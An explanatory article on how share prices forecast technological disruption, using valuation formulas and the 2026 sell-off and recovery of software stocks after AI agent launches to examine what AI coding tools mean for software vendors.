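# Software share prices, expectations about AI, and how well markets anticipate technological disruption

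## How a share price contains a forecast

A share is a claim on part of the cash that a company will produce for its owners. Its price depends on how much cash people expect, so economists and investors often read share prices as forecasts. They do this especially when a new technology arrives, because prices move within minutes of the news, while figures on sales, jobs or productivity take months or years to show the effects.

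Software companies were a large test case in 2026. On 12 January the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI system that carries out multi-step office tasks. By 23 February the S&P Software & Services Index, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, had lost 25% of its value (*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, DeepLearning.AI). Yet most software firms had reported growing revenue, and earnings that met or beat analysts' forecasts (Chessum, *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, 2026). Investors had marked these companies down by about a quarter for losses that had not yet happened. By October the shares had reached new highs for the year (Sunil, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, 2026). Was the earlier fall in prices a forecast, and if so, was it a good one?

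Many of the affected firms sell software as a service (SaaS): customers rent the software over the internet by subscription, often at a price per user, or "seat". Investors feared that AI systems would do work that used to require several seats. They also feared that AI coding agents, which work over many steps with little supervision, might let customers build what they now rent. Malo, Yu and Qiu, in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), describe a coding agent as inspecting the project, editing the files, running the tests and revising its own work, whereas a chat assistant only offers suggestions. They find that customers' capacity to build has risen ahead of any broad shift in what they buy. If that is right, a software firm's share price could fall for good reason well before its accounts showed any damage.

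### The present value of future cash

A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require, and it converts future cash into present value. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar ten years away is worth about 39 cents now. Adding up every future year gives the value of the firm:

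$$V_0=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{CF_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *V*₀ is the value today, *CF*ₜ is the cash that investors expect the firm to generate for them in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate.

Nobody can estimate each year's cash for ever. Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, therefore splits the sum in two. Analysts forecast the first *N* years one by one and then assume that cash grows at a constant rate *g* from there on:

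$$V_0=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{CF_t}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{TV_N}{(1+r)^N},\qquad TV_N=\frac{CF_{N+1}}{r-g}$$

*TV*ₙ is the terminal value, meaning the value of all cash flows after the explicit forecast period, measured as of year *N*. Dividing it by (1 + *r*)ᴺ gives its present value. The expression on the right is the constant-growth formula, which is the sum of a geometric series. Each year's discounted cash flow equals the previous year's multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*), so the sum is finite only if *g* is smaller than *r*. *g* also cannot exceed the economy's long-run growth rate, because the firm would eventually become larger than the economy.

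Suppose investors expect a firm to produce $100 million of cash next year. They expect this to grow 8% a year until year 10 and 3% a year afterwards, and they require a return of 10%. The cash from the first ten years is worth $838 million today. Cash flow reaches about $199.9 million in year 10 and $205.9 million in year 11, so the terminal value as of year 10 is 205.9/(0.10 − 0.03), or about $2,941 million, which is worth $1,134 million today when discounted over ten years. The firm is worth about $1,972 million, and 57.5% of that value comes from cash produced after year 10.

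The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Years 1–10 | After year 10 | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3% growth after year 10, 10% discount rate | 838 | 1,134 | 1,972 | |
| 2% growth after year 10 | 838 | 983 | 1,821 | −7.7% |
| 5% yearly decline after year 10 | 838 | 488 | 1,326 | −32.8% |
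| 11% discount rate | 799 | 906 | 1,705 | −13.5% |

The row with the 5% yearly decline explains much of what is puzzling about 2026. The firm's cash flows stay exactly on the old path for a decade, so no earnings report in those ten years would disappoint anyone. Yet the firm is worth a third less today. Damodaran's textbook chapter *Closure in Valuation* suggests using a negative growth rate when technology is phasing an industry out, and gives the example of typewriter makers after the personal computer arrived.

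### Why subscription firms depend on distant years

Finance researchers use duration to measure how much a share's value depends on cash expected far in the future. Gormsen and Lazarus define duration as the number of years until a firm earns its average cash flow. The traditional formula, which Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004) take from the bond market as a starting point, averages the years until each cash flow, weighted by that cash flow's share of present value. By that formula, the example firm has a duration of about 17 years. At the same discount rate, a firm whose cash flow never grew would have a duration of 11 years.

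Actual share prices depend even more on the distant future. Profits more than ten years away make up about 75% of the equity value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Siddarth S reported for Reuters in April 2026. The bank's analysts calculated that if long-term growth were one percentage point lower, the combined enterprise value of those companies (roughly, the value of their shares plus their net debt) would fall by about 15%. The drop would be about 29% for high-growth companies and about 10% for low-growth ones.

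In the table, cutting growth after year 10 by one point lowers the firm's value by less than 8%. The effect is this small partly because *r* − *g*, the gap between the discount rate and long-run growth, is seven points. With a gap of four points, the same cut would shrink the terminal value by about a fifth. Two careful analysts who differ only slightly about a growth company's future growth can therefore reach very different estimates of its worth.

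Subscriptions push value into later years because the vendor pays early to write the software and win the customer, then collects a fee every year at little extra cost. Suppose a customer pays $100 at the end of the first year and after that has a 5% chance each year of leaving for good. Expected payments then shrink by 5% a year, so the constant-growth formula applies with *g* = −5%. At a 10% discount rate, and ignoring the cost of service, the customer is worth 100/(0.10 + 0.05), or $667. If the yearly chance of leaving is 10% instead, the customer is worth $500, a quarter less. But in the second year the vendor would collect an average of $90 per original customer instead of $95, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a slow quarter.

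Scott Chronert, head of US equity strategy at Citigroup, explained the fall of February 2026 in similar terms. Chronert argued that investors had begun to question the terminal values of software firms, even though the firms' earnings guidance for 2026 and 2027 had risen in aggregate (Chisholm, *It's been a software horror show*, 2026).

### One price and two unknowns

A market-implied expectation is the belief about future cash flows that would justify today's price, given an assumed discount rate. Analysts find it by starting with the price and solving for the cash flows. For example, Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026) estimated that the fall in software valuations implied a drop in expected medium-term revenue growth from 15–20% a year at the recent peak to 5–10%.

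The assumed discount rate matters a great deal. In the last row of the table, investors expect the same cash from the firm as before but require a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, perhaps because the business now looks riskier, and the firm loses 13.5% of its value. An analyst who held the discount rate at 10% would mistake that loss for a forecast of lower sales or profits. This mistake is a real danger in interpreting the 2026 fall, since the same Goldman Sachs article acknowledges that rapid AI innovation warrants a higher risk premium, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Part of the fall may have come from a forecast of lower revenue and part from a higher risk premium, and the share price alone does not show how much each contributed.

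### Efficient markets and the joint hypothesis problem

Most arguments for trusting share prices rest on the idea of an efficient market, which the economist Eugene Fama put into its standard form. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. It follows that nobody can use this information to earn abnormal returns, meaning returns above those that a share's risk would lead one to expect. In symbols:

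$$z_{t+1}=R_{t+1}-E(R_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t),\qquad E(z_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t)=0$$

*R* is the share's return over the next period, Φₜ is the information available now, and *E*(*R* | Φₜ) is the return investors should expect given that information. The condition requires the surprise *z* to average zero, but it doesn't require *z* to be small. Prices in an efficient market can be far wrong year after year, as long as nobody could have known beforehand whether they were too high or too low.

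The condition is surely false if taken literally, because gathering information and trading on it cost money, so no one has a reason to remove the last small error from a price. Fama conceded this two decades later in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991). He preferred a weaker version, which he credited to the economist Michael Jensen, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer covers the cost.

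Market efficiency is also hard to test. To tell whether a share earned an abnormal return, researchers need to know what a normal return would have been, which requires a theory of how much return investors require for each kind of risk. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of that theory. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide Over Market Efficiency* illustrates it with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. Researchers have found returns that contradict the combination of this model and efficiency, but the returns alone can't show whether the model is wrong, the market is inefficient, or both. For this reason, Fama thought it would probably remain impossible to draw precise conclusions about how efficient markets are.

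Cochrane's *Eugene Fama* (2013) shows that when prices across the American stock market are high relative to dividends, returns over the next seven years tend to be low, and vice versa. High prices do not, however, tend to precede higher dividends or profits. Fama's interpretation, as Cochrane describes it, is that investors require higher returns in bad times than in good ones. Others think that people are too optimistic in booms and too pessimistic in slumps, or that indebted funds have to sell when they lose money. Cochrane points out that all these explanations fit the facts so far, and that only a more detailed model could distinguish between them.

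Cochrane's evidence is a reason to be cautious about reading any large price swing as news about future profits, but it applies only partly to software in 2026. Reuters' *Software sell-off disrupts M&A, IPO deals* (2026) reported that in mid-February the sector was about 25% below its October record, while the S&P 500 was up 1%. If investors had become less willing to take risks in general, both would have fallen. They may still have come to require a higher return from software companies in particular.

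The recovery does not resolve the matter either, because a price can fall and then recover without any overreaction. An overreaction is a price move larger than the news warranted, followed by a predictable reversal, while an underreaction is a move smaller than the news warranted, followed by predictable further movement in the same direction. Fama describes a rational process that also produces a fall and a recovery. If investors start to require a higher return, the price drops at once, and the higher returns that follow gradually make up the loss. New information can also raise a price after a sensible fall. Both definitions require the later movement to be predictable, and one reversal, seen afterwards, does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

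Investors may already have been overpricing software shares before the fall. One explanation that Dechow and colleagues discuss for the low later returns on long-duration shares is that investors are irrationally optimistic about them to begin with. Chessum notes that software companies entered 2026 with valuations above the market average. If those valuations were too high, the fall at least partly corrected an earlier mistake, and the AI announcements mainly triggered the correction.

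### Reflecting beliefs, using information well, and being right

Commentators who write that the market is "pricing in" disruption can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that prices reflect what investors believe. A stronger claim, known as market efficiency, is that those beliefs make good use of the available information. The strongest is that the beliefs will turn out to be right.

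Short selling is one piece of evidence that share prices reflect beliefs. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so the volume of borrowed shares roughly indicates how much money investors have bet on a fall. By Chessum's figures, borrowed shares in North American software rose from a little over 0.6% of the sector's market value in the summer of 2025 to 1.2% on 20 January 2026. The resulting share price gives more weight to the beliefs of investors with more money, and none to those of people who do not trade.

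It is much harder to establish whether investors used their information well. *Markets in Focus* (2026), by the index compiler MSCI, suggested that the market might be repricing software businesses faster than disruption was arriving, and pointed out that forecasts of the sector's short-term earnings growth had risen throughout February. Those forecasts are weak evidence of a mistake. In the example above, a firm can lose a third of its value with no change in its first ten years, so we would expect healthy near-term forecasts whether investors judged the later years well or badly. MSCI also found that investors had sold shares across the industry with little distinction between companies. This is stronger evidence that they used their information badly, since a tool that can replace a simple scheduling program cannot so easily replace a bank's core records. Even so, in the first weeks after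 a surprise, investors may not know enough to tell the strong firms from the weak ones.

A single outcome can reveal little about whether the forecast in a share price was right. Suppose a new technology appears and investors think it has a 20% chance of destroying the example firm's industry. The firm will be worth $1,972 million if the industry survives and nothing if it does not. If the discount rate stays the same, the firm's value today is 0.8 × $1,972 million, or about $1,578 million, which is 20% less than before the technology appeared.

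If the industry survives, the price will climb back to $1,972 million, a gain of 25%, and people will say that investors panicked. If the industry dies, the shares will lose all their value, and people will say that investors missed the danger, because the price had fallen by only a fifth. In either case, 20% may have been the best estimate anyone could have made of the chance that the industry would die. At those odds the price was fair, because an 80% chance of gaining 25% exactly balances a 20% chance of losing 100%.

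The price of $1,578 million is also an average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and matches neither of them. The shares in this example fall even though investors think the industry will most likely survive. Shares can therefore drop by a fifth or a quarter while investors generally believe that disruption probably will not come.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that the true chance of destruction was 20%, as investors thought, or 5%. The industry then survives, which had a probability of 80% under the first estimate and 95% under the second. The observer should now favour the 5% estimate, but only by odds of 95 to 80. Destruction would be more informative, but a careful estimate of 20% would still be reasonable.

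Only a record of many cases can provide a better test. If investors had correctly given each of 50 unrelated industries a 20% chance of being destroyed, about ten should have been destroyed. Anything from five to 15 would be unremarkable, but 25 would show that investors had badly underestimated the risk. The record has to include the cases in which nothing happened, which people tend to forget. In a 2010 interview that the economics website Econlib quotes, Fama complained that someone is always calling prices too high, and that people celebrate those who turn out to be right and ignore the others. The cases also have to be independent. Fifty industries that face the same technology in the same year may survive or fail largely together, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single industry would.

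## How AI coding tools can change the value of a software firm

To judge what AI coding tools should do to a software firm's share price, investors first have to work out what the tools will do to its cash flow. There are at least seven effects, and some of them are good for the firm. For a vendor that charges by the seat, yearly cash flow is roughly:

$$\text{customers}\times\text{seats per customer}\times\text{price per seat}+\text{new AI revenue}-\text{engineering}-\text{running costs}-\text{other costs}$$

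Running costs are the costs of serving customers, such as computing and support. Other costs include sales and administration.

| Effect of AI | What it changes | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Customers build their own tools | Fewer customers, or a lower price | Falls |
| Cheaper development brings new rivals | Fewer customers, or a lower price | Falls |
| Customers employ fewer people | Fewer seats | Falls |
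| Agents use the software in place of people | Fewer seats, and customers who can leave more easily | Usually falls |
| The vendor's engineers get more done | Lower engineering costs | Rises, if the vendor keeps the saving |
| AI features incur model fees | Higher running costs | Falls |
| The vendor sells new AI products | New revenue | Rises |

A small loss of revenue can reduce a software firm's cash flow by more than a large saving on engineering adds to it. A hypothetical vendor has 1,000 customers, each paying $500 a year for each of 100 seats, so its revenue is $50 million. It spends $12 million on engineering, $5 million on running the service and $18 million on everything else, which leaves $15 million in cash flow. If customers give up a tenth of their seats, the vendor loses $5 million of revenue and saves perhaps $0.5 million in running costs, so its cash flow falls by 30%. To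 make up the loss from engineering alone, it would have to cut that budget by more than a third.

### When building costs less than buying

Malo and colleagues compare the costs of building and buying software for one customer and one task at a time, because the same product can be essential to one customer and replaceable for another. A company that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files needs a substitute for just those three functions.

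Leaving out the labels for customer and task, the cost of buying over *T* months is:

$$C^{\text{buy}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t+I+A+S$$

Here *p*ₜ is the price in month *t*, *I* is the cost of integration (connecting the software to the customer's other systems), *A* is administration, and *S* is the cost of being locked in to the vendor. The cost of building is:

$$C^{\text{build}}=B(\theta)+V(\theta)+M+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(h_t+m_t(\theta)\bigr)+\lambda F(\theta)$$

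*B* is the cost of implementing the tool, *V* of verifying that it works, and *M* of migrating from the old product. *h*ₜ and *m*ₜ are the monthly costs of hosting and maintenance, and *λF* is the expected cost of failure. *θ* is the capability of the agents, which can affect every term that includes it. Better agents may well lower the cost of implementation, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also lower the costs of verification, maintenance and failure. Fees for the AI models that write and test the tool belong in *B* and *V*. Hosting includes model fees only if the finished tool uses AI.

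Building is the better choice when

$$C^{\text{build}}+\Delta<C^{\text{buy}}$$

where Δ is the net value of things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. A positive Δ favours buying and a negative one favours building.

Malo and colleagues do not estimate these costs. The figures below are invented. They cover three years at a company that pays $15 a month for each of 40 people who use a PDF tool, and $10 a month for each of 300 employees in its payroll system.

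| Cost over three years, in dollars | PDF tool | Payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 21,600 | 108,000 |
| Integration | 500 | 10,000 |
| Administration | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Lock-in | 400 | 10,000 |
| **Total cost of buying** | **24,000** | **140,000** |
| Implementation | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Verification | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Migration | 500 | 15,000 |
| Hosting | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Maintenance | 7,200 | 108,000 |
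| Expected cost of failure | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total cost of building** | **16,000** | **242,000** |
| Δ | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The company should build the PDF tool, since building costs $18,000 (including Δ) and buying costs $24,000. If implementation had cost $30,000, as it might have before coding agents, the company should have bought the tool. Payroll is different because tax rules keep changing and mistakes affect people's wages. Even if agents wrote the payroll system for free and halved the costs of verification and maintenance, building would still cost $163,000 (including Δ), compared with $140,000 for buying.

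The PDF vendor can lose revenue even if the customer never builds anything, and its customer count would not show the loss. Once the customer can build for $18,000, it has no reason to spend more than that on buying. Integration, administration and lock-in costs account for $2,400 of that, so the vendor can charge at most $15,600, which is 28% less than before. Malo and colleagues likewise suggest that vendors may face pressure on prices before they lose any sales.

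Tests of agents also suggest that writing the code is becoming the easy part. On Vibe Code Bench, a test in which agents build web applications from short specifications, Malo and colleagues report scores between 86% and 92% for selected recent models, working in a computing environment the testers had prepared. In *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026), agents had the harder task of building and deploying 30 business systems from long requirements documents. The best model with the OpenHands agent software, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 18%. More than 95% of task failures came before the agents reached the detailed business rules, often while they were setting up the system and connecting its parts. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in that test, so 18% is too low for today's agents. But the failures were concentrated in work that a payroll system requires much more than a PDF tool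 does.

### Which software is easiest to replace

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, sorts business software by how complex, company-specific and regulated it is. Klotz expects companies to shift most towards building their own simple utilities, such as internal dashboards, and custom applications that set them apart from competitors. There should be little change in standard software for regulated work, such as health records, and the least in the core systems that run a bank or a company's accounts. Vendors of regulated software have spent years obtaining certifications. A company that builds its own version also takes on legal responsibility for errors, because the suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim it.

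Klotz also relies on a rule of thumb that operation, maintenance and later changes account for 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost. If agents cut the cost of initial development by 90% and changed nothing else, the lifetime cost would fall by only 18–36%. The rule comes from books published between 1980 and 2002, long before AI could repair programs. Klotz expects agents to reduce upkeep costs moderately, with part of the saving spent on model fees and checking AI-written code. If agents are much better at maintenance than Klotz expects, more complex software will become replaceable too.

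This classification is a set of predictions based on economic theory and what agents could do in early 2026. Klotz did not test it on companies' actual decisions. Malo and colleagues provide a small check. They searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and counted how many had appeared since February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All six candidates to replace Screen Studio, a screen recorder, had appeared since then, as had four of the five for Smallpdf. This fits the prediction that narrow tools come first, but the numbers are small and some of the matches still need checking.

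Klotz expects companies to replace individual modules more often than whole platforms. A vendor could then keep a customer's core contract but lose sales of extra modules. Those lost sales matter if the vendor's share price assumes that existing customers will buy more every year.

### Who keeps the savings

Software vendors use coding agents too, and lower engineering costs would raise their profits if nothing else changed. A vendor can keep the savings if only its own costs fall. But if every vendor's costs fall, each can win customers by charging a little less, and competition passes the savings on to buyers.

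Profits can even fall below their starting level, because high development costs had been keeping rivals out. For example, suppose one vendor holds all 100,000 seats in a market. Serving a seat costs $20 a year, and developing and maintaining the product costs $10 million a year. A newcomer would have the same costs and would expect to win half the seats at the current price. It would break even at $220 a seat, which is $20 for service plus $10 million spread over 50,000 seats. The vendor can therefore charge $220 without attracting a rival, and it earns a profit of $10 million a year.

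Now suppose that coding agents halve development costs for everyone. At first the incumbent still charges $220, and its profit rises to $15 million. But a newcomer can now break even at $120, so the incumbent has to lower its price to $120 to keep rivals out. Its profit then falls to $5 million, half of what it earned before development costs fell. Buyers receive the whole $5 million saving in development costs, plus another $5 million a year that used to be profit.

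If the price cut comes after three years, the firm earns 50% more each year until then. At a discount rate of 10% and with no growth, the firm was worth $100 million before the agents arrived and is worth about $75 million afterwards. Investors who foresaw all this would mark the shares down by about a quarter just before earnings rose.

Klotz thinks vendors are more likely to spend their savings on AI features and tighter integration than to cut prices, but has no data to support this. Such spending would not necessarily leave shareholders better off. If every vendor has to add features to keep its customers, buyers still receive much of the gain because they get better software for the same money. Klotz describes a similar "rarity paradox" for customers who build their own software, in which custom software no longer sets a company apart if every company can afford it.

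Cheaper development appears to be bringing in new products. Malo and colleagues found that projects describing themselves as an "open source alternative" on the code-hosting site GitHub rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the year to October 2026. Few of them may become serious competitors. Copying is already quick in video games, where a product can be small and players can see most of how it works. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* reports that people can use AI to make a cheap imitation of a game in a few hours.

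### Why incumbents may keep their profits

A competitor that makes a good copy of a program does not also get the original's customers. Economists use the term complementary assets for the other things a firm needs to make money from an invention. Malo and colleagues cite the economist David Teece, who explained in 1986 that assets such as distribution and service can sustain a firm even when its product becomes easier to imitate. For a software vendor, these assets might also include connections to other programs, security certifications and years of customers' records.

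These assets can reverse the result of the last example. Suppose they are strong enough that a newcomer expects to win only 20,000 seats. Even if development costs half as much as before, the newcomer would need to charge $270 a seat to break even. If buyers will pay no more than $220, it stays out. The incumbent keeps its price and its profit rises permanently to $15 million, making the firm worth 50% more. The incumbent's productivity gain is the same in both examples, so whether AI raises or lowers its value depends almost entirely on how many customers a rival could win.

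Complementary assets protect the firm that owns them, which may not be the firm that wrote the best software. A small vendor with an excellent product but few customers is in a weak position, because a larger company can now copy the product cheaply and sell it to its existing customers.

### Fewer seats and a weaker hold on users

A vendor that charges by the seat also depends on how many people its customers employ. If a customer-service department of 100 can do the same work with 80, it needs 20 fewer licences, and the vendor loses a fifth of its revenue from that department even though it keeps the customer. The loss will be smaller if cheaper service leads the company to offer more of it. The vendor could also charge for something else, such as each case resolved, and Klotz expects that vendors may change their pricing to defend their existing business.

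Agents that use software in place of people could weaken one of the vendor's complementary assets, users' habits. Employees who have spent years with a program are reluctant to learn another. If they give their instructions to an agent and rarely open the program, they may hardly notice when the company replaces it. The agent's supplier can then take over the relationship with the user, and perhaps much of the revenue. Windows Central's *Adobe and other SaaS stocks are taking a beating* describes a perception that agents could fully automate many traditional software systems, with the money going to companies such as Microsoft that offer agents at scale. This perception can affect share prices, but it is not evidence that customers have changed their spending.

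Klotz argues the opposite. Vendors are building AI assistants into their own products, and a customer that leaves would lose an assistant adapted to how that customer works. AI could therefore make it easier or harder for a vendor to keep its customers, depending largely on whether they come to rely on the vendor's assistant or on someone else's.

### Model fees and new products

A vendor pays almost nothing each time a customer uses an ordinary program, but an AI feature costs it money at every use, either in fees to a model provider or in computing. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to a subscription that sells for $30 per user a month, and each request costs two cents. An employee who makes 200 requests a month costs the vendor $4, but one who makes 2,000 costs $40, which is more than the subscription brings in. The vendor can limit use or charge for it, but either may annoy the customers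 who like the assistant most.

Model fees may fall quickly. Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a coding benchmark, fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025. But rivals also benefit from lower fees, so competition may lead firms to pass this saving on to buyers too.

New AI products are the most direct way for a vendor to gain. TIME (2026) reported that Adobe's yearly subscription revenue from AI had tripled in a year, and that video generation with its Firefly models had increased eightfold. The tripling is hard to judge without the starting amount, and some of the revenue may have come from customers who switched from one Adobe subscription to another. Windows Central wrote that Firefly did not seem to be winning Adobe users.

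### Free copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office

The ArtCraft project is a hard case for many of these arguments. In the autumn of 2026 the software engineer Brandon Thomas, frustrated by Adobe's subscription costs and cancellation fees, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* reported that versions of Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint followed. Malo and colleagues found that the project had created 12 applications by 7 October and grown to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or made requests, and 876 proposed changes to the code.

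AI-written clones of Adobe and Office products were appearing in 2026, and *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) called them "mostly-functional". *There's a vibe-coded Adobe Creative Suite clone, and it's pretty good* (AppleInsider, 2026) was more positive still ("vibe-coded" means written by an AI from instructions in plain language). But a mostly functional clone can still lack the function that a customer needs. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) tried the replacement for Lightroom, Adobe's photo-editing program. It could not import the unprocessed files from Downes's camera and offered the compressed versions instead, which Downes did not consider a real substitute.

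Thomas first projected that the Adobe replacements would match the originals almost completely within a month. According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the project's own plan rated them 45% ready for real work and estimated that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of work by agents. If that estimate was right and the work could be divided evenly, 50 agents working in parallel could finish it in less than four days. Yet on 12 November, Rao's *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (2026) still described the tools as being in development.

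A free clone removes most of the implementation cost for a customer, but the customer still has to check that the program works, move its files, and rely on someone to maintain 2.6 million lines of very new code. Adobe had free competitors before ArtCraft, including Canva's Affinity, which, according to Creative Bloq, can do most of what people do in Photoshop and Illustrator. Rao notes that many earlier alternatives required users to learn a different layout, whereas ArtCraft imitates Adobe's. The clones therefore threaten the advantage Adobe gets from users' habits more than earlier free programs did.

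The legal status of these clones is uncertain. Thomas says that ArtCraft copied nothing under copyright. The ArtCraft project calls its work "clean room", meaning that its developers did not look at the original code, but Malo and colleagues treat this claim as unproven. Koebler says such clones are in a copyright "grey zone". The uncertainty should matter most to large companies, which would face costly disruption if a court ruled against a program that thousands of their employees used. A freelancer who would save hundreds of dollars a year risks much less by trying a clone, so Adobe is more likely to lose freelancers first.

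## The fall and recovery of software shares in 2026

The table shows the main moves during 2026 in the S&P 500 software and services index, which Reuters used in much of its coverage. The index contains the software companies in the S&P 500 and some firms that sell technology services, such as Accenture. Most of the figures come from Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) and Jose's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026).

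| From | To | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 peak | 3 February 2026 | −26% |
| 12 January 2026 | 23 February 2026 | −25% |
| 27 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | nearly −13% |
| Late January 2026 | April 2026 low | more than −26% |
| End of 2025 | 6 October 2026 | +5% |

The periods overlap, so adding up the falls would count some of them twice, but together they give a rough idea of how low the index went. If the October peak was 100, the index stood at about 85 on 27 January, 74 on 3 February and 63 at its lowest point in April. The total fall was about 37%, considerably more than any single row of the table shows. Between 3 February and the April low, the index fell by about 15%.

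### The pressure of 2025

Investors had reasons to worry about software companies before 2026. Ford and Reinicke (2026) write in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* that Anthropic's coding tools helped transform software development in 2025. Many software vendors were also reporting disappointing results from their own AI products. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had 15 million paying users in January 2026, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use the company's software. Singh reports in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption* that by 5 February, short sellers had been increasing their bets against medium-sized and large software companies for three months.

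Software shares' lag behind the wider market since 2022 probably came from the first weeks of 2026, so one popular comparison overstates the earlier pressure on them. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in early February that IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds software shares, had gained 61% since the end of 2022, while the S&P 500 had gained 81% and an index of chip-related shares had more than tripled. Struta (2026) reported that a similar software index fell more than 20% between the start of 2026 and 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat. If IGV fell by about 20% too, it had roughly doubled by the end of 2025, which put it ahead of the S&P 500 but far behind chip shares.

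Figures in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) imply that the IGV fund lost only about 6% between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

### Claude Cowork and its plug-ins

On 12 January, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, which can build simple apps, edit and organise the files on a user's computer, and sort through data. Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported six days later that SaaS shares had fallen 15% since the start of the year. Shares in Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had just had their worst week since 2022. Semafor did not say which shares the 15% figure covered, and some of the fall may have come before the launch.

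In late January, several software makers published disappointing results. Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value in one day after revenue growth slowed in its cloud business, Advisor Perspectives reported. The S&P 500 software and services index fell for seven trading days in a row, starting on 28 January.

Anthropic released its industry plug-ins on Friday 30 January, when the index had already fallen for two days. Each plug-in equips Cowork for a particular kind of work, and the first set included plug-ins for legal review, sales, marketing and data analysis. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, writes that Anthropic had presented them as a relatively minor update. The announcement of the legal tool, which could review contracts, was four paragraphs long. But Ford and Reinicke report that one analyst thought sales, marketing or finance software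 might soon face the same threat as legal software.

### The selling of February

The most dramatic day was Tuesday 3 February, when S&P's software index fell nearly 4%, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026).

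Shares of companies that sell legal and financial information fell more than those of most software makers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 16% that day, its largest one-day drop on record. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, lost nearly 20%, and London Stock Exchange Group, a large supplier of financial data, lost almost 13%.

The selling reached Europe on 3 February. The next day it continued there and in the United States, and spread to Asia. RELX, a British company that supplies analytics to lawyers, fell about 4%. Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and the security firm CrowdStrike lost between 2% and 6.6%. In Japan, NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell between 8% and 11%. An index of Indian software exporters lost 6% in what Singh describes as its worst session in nearly six years.

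By 5 February investors were no longer selling all these companies together. During trading that day the S&P index was down another 2.8% and Salesforce 3.3%, but RELX was up 2.9% and London Stock Exchange Group 5.8%. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that day and promoted its ability to do financial research. The financial-data company FactSet then fell 10%. On 6 February software shares recovered 2%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

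The calm did not last. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in AppLovin, whose software helps app makers advertise, fell 19.7% on 12 February even though its quarterly profit had beaten analysts' forecasts. By then investors were also selling shares in property brokers and insurers, and a Barclays strategist described investors as being in "sell first think later" mode (iTiger's *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI*). On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell.

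Analysts disagreed at the time about whether the selling made sense. Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan thought it illogical to conclude from a personal productivity tool that every company would write and maintain its own replacement for its most important software. Michael O'Rourke of Jonestrading did not think the fall was an overreaction, because people had talked for two years about AI changing the world and were now seeing signs of it. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs warned that good results in the next few quarters would often not be enough to rule out the long-term danger.

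### What the trillion-dollar losses counted

News reports put the loss of market value at between $285 billion and $2 trillion, depending on the companies and periods covered.

| Loss | Which shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $357 billion | Microsoft alone | One day in late January | Advisor Perspectives |
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Bloomberg |
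| About $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | Six sessions to 4 February | Reuters |
| More than $950 billion | The same index, before the market closed | 28 January to 5 February | Singh |
| Almost $1 trillion | Shares in an iShares software fund | Seven days to about 4 February | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $2 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | October 2025 peak to about mid-February | iTiger |

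The $285 billion loss includes losses for lenders, data providers and asset managers as well as software companies.

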